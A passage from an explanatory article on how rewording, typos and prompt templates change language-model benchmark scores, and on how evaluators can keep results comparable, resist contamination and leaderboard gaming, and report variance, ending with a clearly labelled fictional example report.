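| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 94.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 84.6 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, but almost 9% of the items flipped.

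The paper's headline mismatch rate of up to 23% can include changes other than flips between right and wrong. On the two factual tests, the graders could also mark an answer as "not attempted", and a change from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a mismatch. Qwen 3 1.7B (2025) had a mismatch rate of 23% on TruthfulQA, but its correctness flipped on only about 11% of items. The smallest Qwen 3 model's correctness did flip on 23% of MATH-500 items, though that figure comes from only 129 problems.

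Faulty paraphrases probably explain part of the fall from 94% to 70% on GSM8K. Each question had about eight paraphrases. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults were independent, 28% of questions would have at least one faulty one, enough to account for the whole fall. Requiring GPT-5 as well as GPT-4.1-mini to approve each paraphrase reduced the mismatch rate on GSM8K from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B (2024). Faulty wordings distort a strong model's results more, as in the earlier example of the sturdier model.

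### Do larger models vary less?

As models grow, rewording a question less often changes whether they answer it correctly. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 (2025), from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning before the answer. The flip columns show the percentage of items whose correctness differed between the original wording and the majority of paraphrases.

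| Size | GSM8K flips, no reasoning | GSM8K flips, reasoning | MATH-500 flips, no reasoning | MATH-500 flips, reasoning | Fall in GSM8K average, no reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17.7 | 12.5 | 23.3 | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| 1.7B | 11.4 | 7.2 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 4B | 5.7 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 8B | 4.8 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 14B | 3.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 32B | 4.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

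The average on GSM8K fell by around 5 points at every size, even though flips were much rarer in larger models. A few bad paraphrases per hundred could produce this pattern, because they lower the average for every model but seldom change the majority answer. Larger models flip less partly because the questions are easier for them. A model that gets 94% right has few borderline items, so these results don't show that size improves robustness separately from ability.

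Larger models also seem to handle typos better. Swapping neighboring characters lowered GSM8K accuracy by 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B (both from 2024), although Zhu and colleagues tested the larger model on only 100 items.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families for internal instability. They blanked out different combinations of words in a question and calculated how much each combination contributed to the log-odds of the correct answer. Then they changed only the letter case or separators in the template and repeated the calculation. Their score divides the size of the change in each contribution by the average of its absolute values before and after. A contribution that goes from 0.6 to 0.2 scores 0.4/0.4,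 or 1, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum.

Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (2024) to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 (2024), and larger models within a series scored lower. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, were less stable than ordinary models, even with similar numbers of parameters in use. These scores cannot be converted into accuracy points. Even when a model gave the same answer under two templates, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed substantially.

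### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning reduced flips on paraphrased mathematics and the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA at all six sizes of Qwen 3. On SimpleQA, it raised the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes. The largest model's rate rose from 15% to 20.5% because it switched more between wrong answers and no answer. That model got only about 4% of the questions right, and its correctness flipped on about 2% of them with or without reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the results with reasoning cover fewer questions (840 instead of 1,024 for the largest model on SimpleQA).

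Reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4 less sensitive to typos on average. Neighboring-key typos lowered its average score by 14.7 points at high reasoning effort and 9.3 points with reasoning off. This is weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning amplifies the problem, because they used 100 items from each of four tests. The 5.4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points if we treat the samples as independent, though using the same items for both settings probably makes it smaller. The effect also varied by test. Reasoning increased the drop from 11 to 19 points on reading comprehension but reduced it from 16 to 8 on questions about everyday physics.

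Some of the typos changed the question. Swapping the digits of "12" in the item about Mara's pencils makes them boxes of 21 and changes the correct answer from 69 to 132. In an analysis of 237 originally correct GSM8K answers from four open models, 77% became wrong when a swap affected a number and 33% when it didn't. The paper treats numbers as information the model can't recover from the rest of the text, but a reader couldn't recover them either. These prompts therefore don't preserve the question's meaning, and the results overstate the models' sensitivity to typos on mathematics.

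### Do examples in the prompt help?

Worked examples reduce sensitivity to wording but don't remove it. Qin and colleagues found that, for most models, the first example reduced internal instability more than later ones did.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) took 100 items from each of 78 multiple-choice data sets and varied five features of the prompt together: the instruction (13 versions), the option labels (6), the separators between options (7), the order of options (6) and the number of examples (none or five). This gives 6,552 prompts per item. The published data contain about 250 million answers from Llama, OLMoE and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all released by early 2025. Scores varied less with five examples, but the range across prompts still exceeded 20 points on every data set plotted in the paper. Examples made little difference on a test of social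 reasoning and on law questions. Because examples also show the model what form of answer to give, some of the reduction in variation may come from fewer grading errors.

The widest range in the study was on HellaSwag, where OLMoE's accuracy ran from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. The order of options may explain much of this. One order puts the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% whenever the correct answer was elsewhere. When Habba and colleagues averaged over the other features, changing the instruction moved Mistral's accuracy by 8 points. This average is a better guide to the effect of wording alone.

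Some models answered certain items wrong under every prompt. Random guessing on a four-option question would succeed about a quarter of the time, so thousands of failures in a row mean the model consistently favors a wrong option. The model may have learned a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong. A tester should check the answer key before describing such items as beyond the model's ability.

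The data also suggest a way to look for a model's best prompt with fewer answers. Choosing the best value of each feature separately worked better than choosing the highest-scoring prompt seen so far, a method that became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. The average score for each feature value draws on many prompts, so it depends less on luck.

### Can training make a model ignore the prompt's form?

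Ordinary instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, somewhat reduces the effects of wording. In Qin and colleagues' study, almost all the instruction-trained models were more stable internally than the versions without that training.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tried to train models directly for stability across templates. It trained Llama (1B and 8B, 2024) and Qwen 3 (0.6B and 8B, 2025) on 48 data sets with several templates each, and tested them on 11 others. On average, the gap between the best and worst templates was 54% smaller when one template was used for every item than when templates were picked separately for each item. A 50-point gap, for example, would shrink to about 23. Most of the sensitivity therefore came from templates that suited some items and not others, so removing a few bad templates wouldn't eliminate it.

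During training, each template produces a small adjustment, called a gradient, for every parameter. On the smaller Llama model, at least two templates produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of parameters. The thesis introduces a method that drops the smallest adjustments, finds which direction has more support, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. For adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives 1.33, while this method gives 2.5.

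The method roughly halved the variance of an item's score across templates on the two small models, but its advantage disappeared on the two 8B models. The 8B models were also trained differently, using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. The thesis attributes the lost advantage to LoRA, but the experiment doesn't separate LoRA's effect from that of model size. Greater consistency didn't always mean more correct answers. On one of the six items examined by hand, the trained model gave the same wrong answer with every template.

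Across the thesis's training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at 34% of the average score for Llama 8B and 57% for Llama 1B. These scores measured how closely the generated text matched a reference answer. The gap shrank for every model when scoring was instead based on whether the correct option had the highest probability, so part of the gap came from the form of the answers. Training on several templates also improved results over training on one by more when the test reused those templates than when it used new ones. A tester should therefore include newly written templates, since a model may be steady only on familiar ones.

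### A medical example

Evidence from specialized fields can be harder to interpret. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with 100 samples per condition. The main measure, "response rate", was 98% to 99% with the original questions, about 96% with medical terms replaced by synonyms, and 93% to 95% with sentence structure changed. Medical training did not clearly help. When sentence structure changed, BioLlama3 lost 5.8 points and Llama 3 lost 4.6.

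The paper defines response rate as the share of valid responses but calls similar figures accuracy in its conclusion. An accuracy of 99% would be implausibly high for GPT-3.5 on this test. One of its example substitutions, "stethoscope" for "auscultation", replaces an examination with an instrument. The study therefore doesn't establish how often harmless rewording makes a medical answer wrong, and it tested only old models.

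### What happens inside the model

Typos and paraphrases probably reduce accuracy in different ways. A typo can break a familiar word into several unusual tokens (text fragments). Zhu and colleagues gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters GSM8K questions containing typos. They then replaced the models' internal representations of the misspelled words, their attention patterns (how much weight the model gives each token), or both with those from the clean questions. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Restoring attention alone made three of the four worse, presumably because it directed the models to words that were still garbled.

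Paraphrases usually consist of familiar words, so they need another explanation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. If two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states h₀ and h₁, the difference in the log-probability of the correct answer is approximately bounded:

|difference in log-probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

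where g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in h₀. In Llama 3.2 3B (2024), the distance between the two states grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, which leaves room for different answers.

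The distances in the two models aren't directly comparable, because Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's states to length 1, which limits distances to 2. They evidently didn't do this for the language model, where one distance is 70, so part of the growth may just reflect larger numbers in later layers. The formula is also an approximation for states that are close together, and a high upper bound doesn't mean the actual difference is large. Sensitivity fell when they forced the two states to be equal at one layer, but that is close to what one would expect from giving the later layers more similar input. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, so their explanation may not apply to much larger ones.

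### Agents and newer models

All these studies used single questions. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, also receives a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a description of each tool. Small wording effects could add up over a long task. If a less clear tool description lowers the chance of success at each step from 99% to 97%, and every one of 20 steps must succeed, the agent's success rate falls from 82% to 54%. The loss might be smaller in practice because agents can detect mistakes and retry.

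To measure wording effects in an agent, a tester can reword the task, the system prompt and the tool descriptions separately, without changing the tools. The new descriptions need to keep every parameter name, unit and limit, because dropping one would change the task. Each version also needs several runs, since an early random choice can change the agent's later steps.

GPT-5.4 was the strongest commercial model in these studies, and none of them tested a model released in the second half of 2026. The Qwen 3 results suggest that newer reasoning models will flip less often on paraphrased mathematics, but the typo results don't suggest the same for noisy text. A pilot with a few hundred items and several checked wordings of each is a better guide to a current model than the figures here.

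## Keeping results comparable between laboratories and over time

Suppose a laboratory tests a model in January and publishes its prompts, and another laboratory gives the same prompts to a newer model in December. The newer model's developer may have trained it on those prompts. If the second laboratory writes new prompts instead, nobody can have trained on them, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

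Even new wordings of the same items can shift a score. In the earlier budget example, a model's average score varied across templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. If two laboratories each drew five such templates and tested the same model, their scores could differ by 2.5 points, however many items they used.

Preventing gaming requires new items as well as new wordings. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, models gained 25 points from training on published questions, and 19 of those points carried over to paraphrases. However, items usually differ in difficulty more than wordings do.

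### Public, private and renewed test sets

A laboratory can publish the program that generates its prompts but keep the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, secret until after the test. Anyone can then run the program with that seed and get the same prompts. Before the test, the laboratory should publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed, which commits it to that seed without revealing it. Otherwise it could try many seeds and reveal the one that gave its preferred model the best results. When a language model writes the paraphrases, the seed may not reproduce them exactly, so the laboratory should store the texts and publish a fingerprint of those instead. The main weakness of this method is that developers can run the public program and train on its output.

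Another option is to keep the test private and publish a small sample, so that developers can see the format. If older models score the same on the sample and the private set, but a new model does much better on the sample, its developer may have trained it on the sample. But outsiders can't check the private prompts for defects, and testing a commercial model over the internet reveals the prompts to the company that runs it.

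NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* avoids that leak by testing submitted models in a closed environment. The program started in July 2026 with three image-analysis tasks, so it doesn't yet cover reworded text. NIST (2026) plans to expand to hundreds of tests and publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

The third option is scheduled renewal. Every six months, for example, the laboratory could publish and retire a third of its prompts, add new ones, and keep some unpublished anchors to link the versions. This limits how long a leak can affect results, but the laboratory has to calibrate new prompts each time.

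A public generator with a committed seed seems the best choice for measuring mean accuracy over random wordings, because outsiders can check everything afterwards. Adversarial wordings take many model calls to find, so it makes more sense to keep them private and reuse them.

### Linking an old set to a new one

In this example, a laboratory renews its test in 2027 but keeps five anchors, which are items with fixed wording, from 2026. Each year, it estimates each anchor's total difficulty (item difficulty plus wording severity) on a scale where the average ability of that year's reference panel is zero. The 2027 panel is stronger, so the same anchors look easier on the 2027 scale.

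| Anchor | 2026 | 2027, no leak | Difference | 2027, anchor E leaked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | | 1.0 |

Without a leak, adding 0.5 converts any 2027 value to the 2026 scale. A new model with an ability of 0.7 on the 2027 scale has an ability of 1.2 on the 2026 scale, which gives it a 73% chance on anchor C.

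If most of the 2027 panel trained on anchor E, that anchor looks far easier and the average difference doubles to 1.0. The laboratory would then place the new model at 1.7 and predict a score of 82% on anchor C. Every 2027 model is placed 0.5 too high, including any that never saw anchor E. The ranking within 2027 hardly changes, so the error appears only as false progress since 2026.

Using the median difference instead of the average gives 0.5 even with the leak, and so does dropping anchor E as an outlier. Neither method works if most of the anchors leak, because the sound ones then look like the outliers. A safer check is to run a few 2026 models on the new prompts. Their abilities haven't changed, so a model that was at 0.3 on the 2026 scale should be at about −0.2 on the 2027 scale. This requires models that the laboratory can still run, which often means open ones.

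Wrong answer keys can also reveal a leak, since a model that solves the problem is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses, usually for training) that agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They couldn't tell whether it had been trained on the benchmarks or tuned too closely to them.

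Each link has a random error, and these errors build up over repeated renewals. If each link has a standard error of 0.1, a comparison across four renewals has a standard error of 0.2. Keeping some of the original anchors in every version allows a direct link to the first version.

### How much a free choice of setup is worth

A developer who can choose the test setup, or submit many versions of a model, can publish the luckiest result. Messing cites a case in which a developer privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the top score. If the variants are equally good and the setup adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is

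σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)],

where K is the number of attempts and each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. For 27 attempts, the second factor is about 2.0.

Messing estimated this gain from 4,676 Arena comparisons, in points on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected win rates. With one judging model and one judge prompt, the best of 27 attempts gains 56 points, enough to win 58% of comparisons against an equally good model. Averaging over five judge prompts and three judging models reduces the gain by 43%, to 32 points. Averaging over only the prompts or only the judging models reduces it to 46 points, about the same as with human voters.

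The 43% applies to a sample with a median of only 163 comparisons per model. With 3,464 per model, Messing projects gains of 41 points for the single setup and 7 for the averaged one, an 83% reduction. Extra comparisons remove sampling noise but not the effect of choosing a favorable judge.

These figures concern the judges' instructions, but the formula also applies to question templates. If templates shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who tries 27 templates and publishes the best score gains about 4 points. If the rules require an average over five random templates but the developer can redraw the five 27 times, the gain is about 1.8 points. If the evaluator draws the templates after the developer has submitted the model, the developer cannot choose among them. Neither rule prevents a developer from withdrawing bad results or training on data from the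 leaderboard, both of which Messing also mentions.

### What official guidance covers

NIST's AI 800-3, a report on statistical models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. The difference can decide whether one model counts as better than another. Suppose two models score 80% and 83% on 198 questions, with eight runs of each question, and variation between runs contributes a variance of 0.04 per answer. The margin of error for benchmark accuracy is about 1 point, so the second model is clearly better on these questions. For generalized accuracy the margin is about 5 points, and the two models' intervals overlap heavily.

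NIST tested its methods on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. It found that the usual formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but more runs or a statistical model can narrow the interval. On two tasks with average scores of about 83%, the models answered individual questions about tables more consistently than questions about logical fallacies, a difference that the averages alone would hide. Neither kind of accuracy covers rewordings unless the evaluator adds wording to the statistical model.

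The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most detailed advice on prompts. It recommends grading every model the same way but allows prompts to vary with the purpose of the test. A test of a model's best performance may need prompts tailored to that model. Evaluators should record every prompt change and its effect on results, keep complete logs, and number each version of a test.

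Following a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and 20–30% for the final test. On a benchmark with 198 questions, this leaves only 40 to 59 for the final test, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of almost 6 points. The Network accepts that the number of items matters more than the percentages. It suggests using the exploratory items to check that a hosted model performs about as well as its developer reported, but 2 to 5 items would reveal only a drastic fault. It recommends running each item several times but makes no similar recommendation about testing several wordings.

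According to the Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that the test supports its own conclusion, and external validity that the result holds outside the test. A score from one prompt template could lack external validity, but these principles don't specify how many wordings are enough.

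MLCommons originally graded its safety benchmark, AILuminate, with several judging models, but since version 1.2 it has used a single deterministic evaluator that it trained itself. This makes grading repeatable, though any bias in the evaluator now affects every result. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks, including AILuminate, and found none that measured how much of the variation in scores came from prompts.

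NIST's draft guide on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, goes further than the Network's by including a section on analysis and reporting. NIST's later TEVV-Athlon draft could make comparison harder. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as helping organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on a universal test. Scores from these separate evaluations would be comparable only if the organizations shared some anchors.

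### A shared format for results

Two published scores for the same model and benchmark can differ because of unreported settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model whose published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 differed because of the evaluation software. The paper's shared format records who ran a test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the results. An optional file holds every prompt, answer and score.

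The format accepts incomplete records to encourage use, and many are very incomplete. On average across 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature. Complete records can reveal errors. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran 14 published tests on three models, one test had selected different examples because the order of the data had changed. On another, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers, all marked wrong, while the new runs produced text.

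*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the token limit. For 98% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so there was usually no second result to compare. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation.

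For a study of wordings, the file of individual answers is the most useful part of the format, because another laboratory can use it to re-grade the answers or recalculate the variance components. An evaluator could state the population of wordings and the search budget in the format's field for extra details.

### Whether more tasks help

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked how to make leaderboards for AI agents more reliable. They analyzed 22 benchmarks on which models work through a scaffold, or harness, of prompts and tools. Messing treats different scaffolds as different prompt wordings.

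The study defines the reliability of a model ranking as

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/T + σ²_MS/S + σ²_E/(TS)),

where T and S are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MT and σ²_MS are the variances of models' particular advantages on certain tasks and with certain scaffolds, and σ²_E is the remaining variance. Reliability is 1 when the observed scores would match the models' average results over all similar tasks and scaffolds. With invented variances of 1, 1, 0.8 and 3.29, the formula gives:

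| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.79 |

Doubling the scaffolds and halving the tasks takes the same number of runs but improves the reliability of model rankings much more than adding unlimited tasks would. In the real data, unlimited tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097. Model rankings had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold). These leaderboards are therefore much more reliable for choosing a finished agent than for comparing the underlying models.

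Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings across varied agent tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. This wouldn't necessarily help someone interested only in programming. The estimates of scaffold effects are rough because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

The formula also applies with wordings in place of scaffolds. If different templates suit different models, adding templates will improve a ranking in a way that adding items can't.

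### An example report

This report describes a fictional model, Larch-2, and all its figures are invented. A real report would also name the exact versions of the models and software.

| Entry | Result or setting |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Mean accuracy on two-step arithmetic word problems, with room to write out the working |
| Wording population | Phrasings that fluent adult English speakers would use: 60% item paraphrases, 25% instruction wordings, 15% layouts |
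| Sample | 1,200 private items, five wordings drawn separately for each item, two runs of each wording (12,000 calls) |
| Generator settings | Two paraphrasing models from different developers, temperature 0.7; instructions public; fingerprint of all prompts published before testing |
| Defect audit | 4 of 400 randomly chosen wordings defective (1%); reviewers also checked all 142 wordings that failed in the adversarial test and replaced 31 defective ones with the next-worst valid wording |
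| Grader | One judging model, shown the original item and answer key; in human checks of 500 answers per family, it rejected at most 1% of correct answers and accepted at most 2% of wrong ones |
| Mean accuracy | 84.0% (95% interval 82.3% to 85.7%) |
| Variance of a single answer | Items 0.080, wordings 0.030, runs 0.024 |
| Spread over wordings | On 18% of items, right in both runs of at least one wording and wrong in both runs of another |
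| Adversarial result | 61% (55% to 67%) on the worst valid wording of each of 300 random items; 20 candidates per item, 10 runs of each, final answers only; score based on 20 new runs of the chosen wording |
| Severity scale | Log-odds, with the plain template at 0; panel of 30 models, none from Larch-2's developer; average severity 0.1 for random wordings and 0.4 for the adversarial ones |
| Link to last year | 40 unpublished anchors; standard error 0.05 |
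| Known limits | English only; any effect of the two generators' shared style remains in the mean; a longer search would probably lower the adversarial score |

The interval for mean accuracy uses a standard error calculated from the variances, √(0.080/1,200 + 0.030/6,000 + 0.024/12,000), or 0.86 points, almost all of it from the choice of items. Larch-2's fall from 84% to 61% corresponds to a severity of at least 1.2, three times the panel's average, so the search mostly found wordings that are hard for this model in particular.

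A second laboratory could repeat the main test with the same items and newly drawn wordings. The choice of items would then affect both scores equally, so the scores would differ only because of variation in wording and between runs. The two means should agree to within about 0.7 points in 95% of cases. A larger gap would suggest that the laboratories differ in something else, such as the grader or how the model is hosted.
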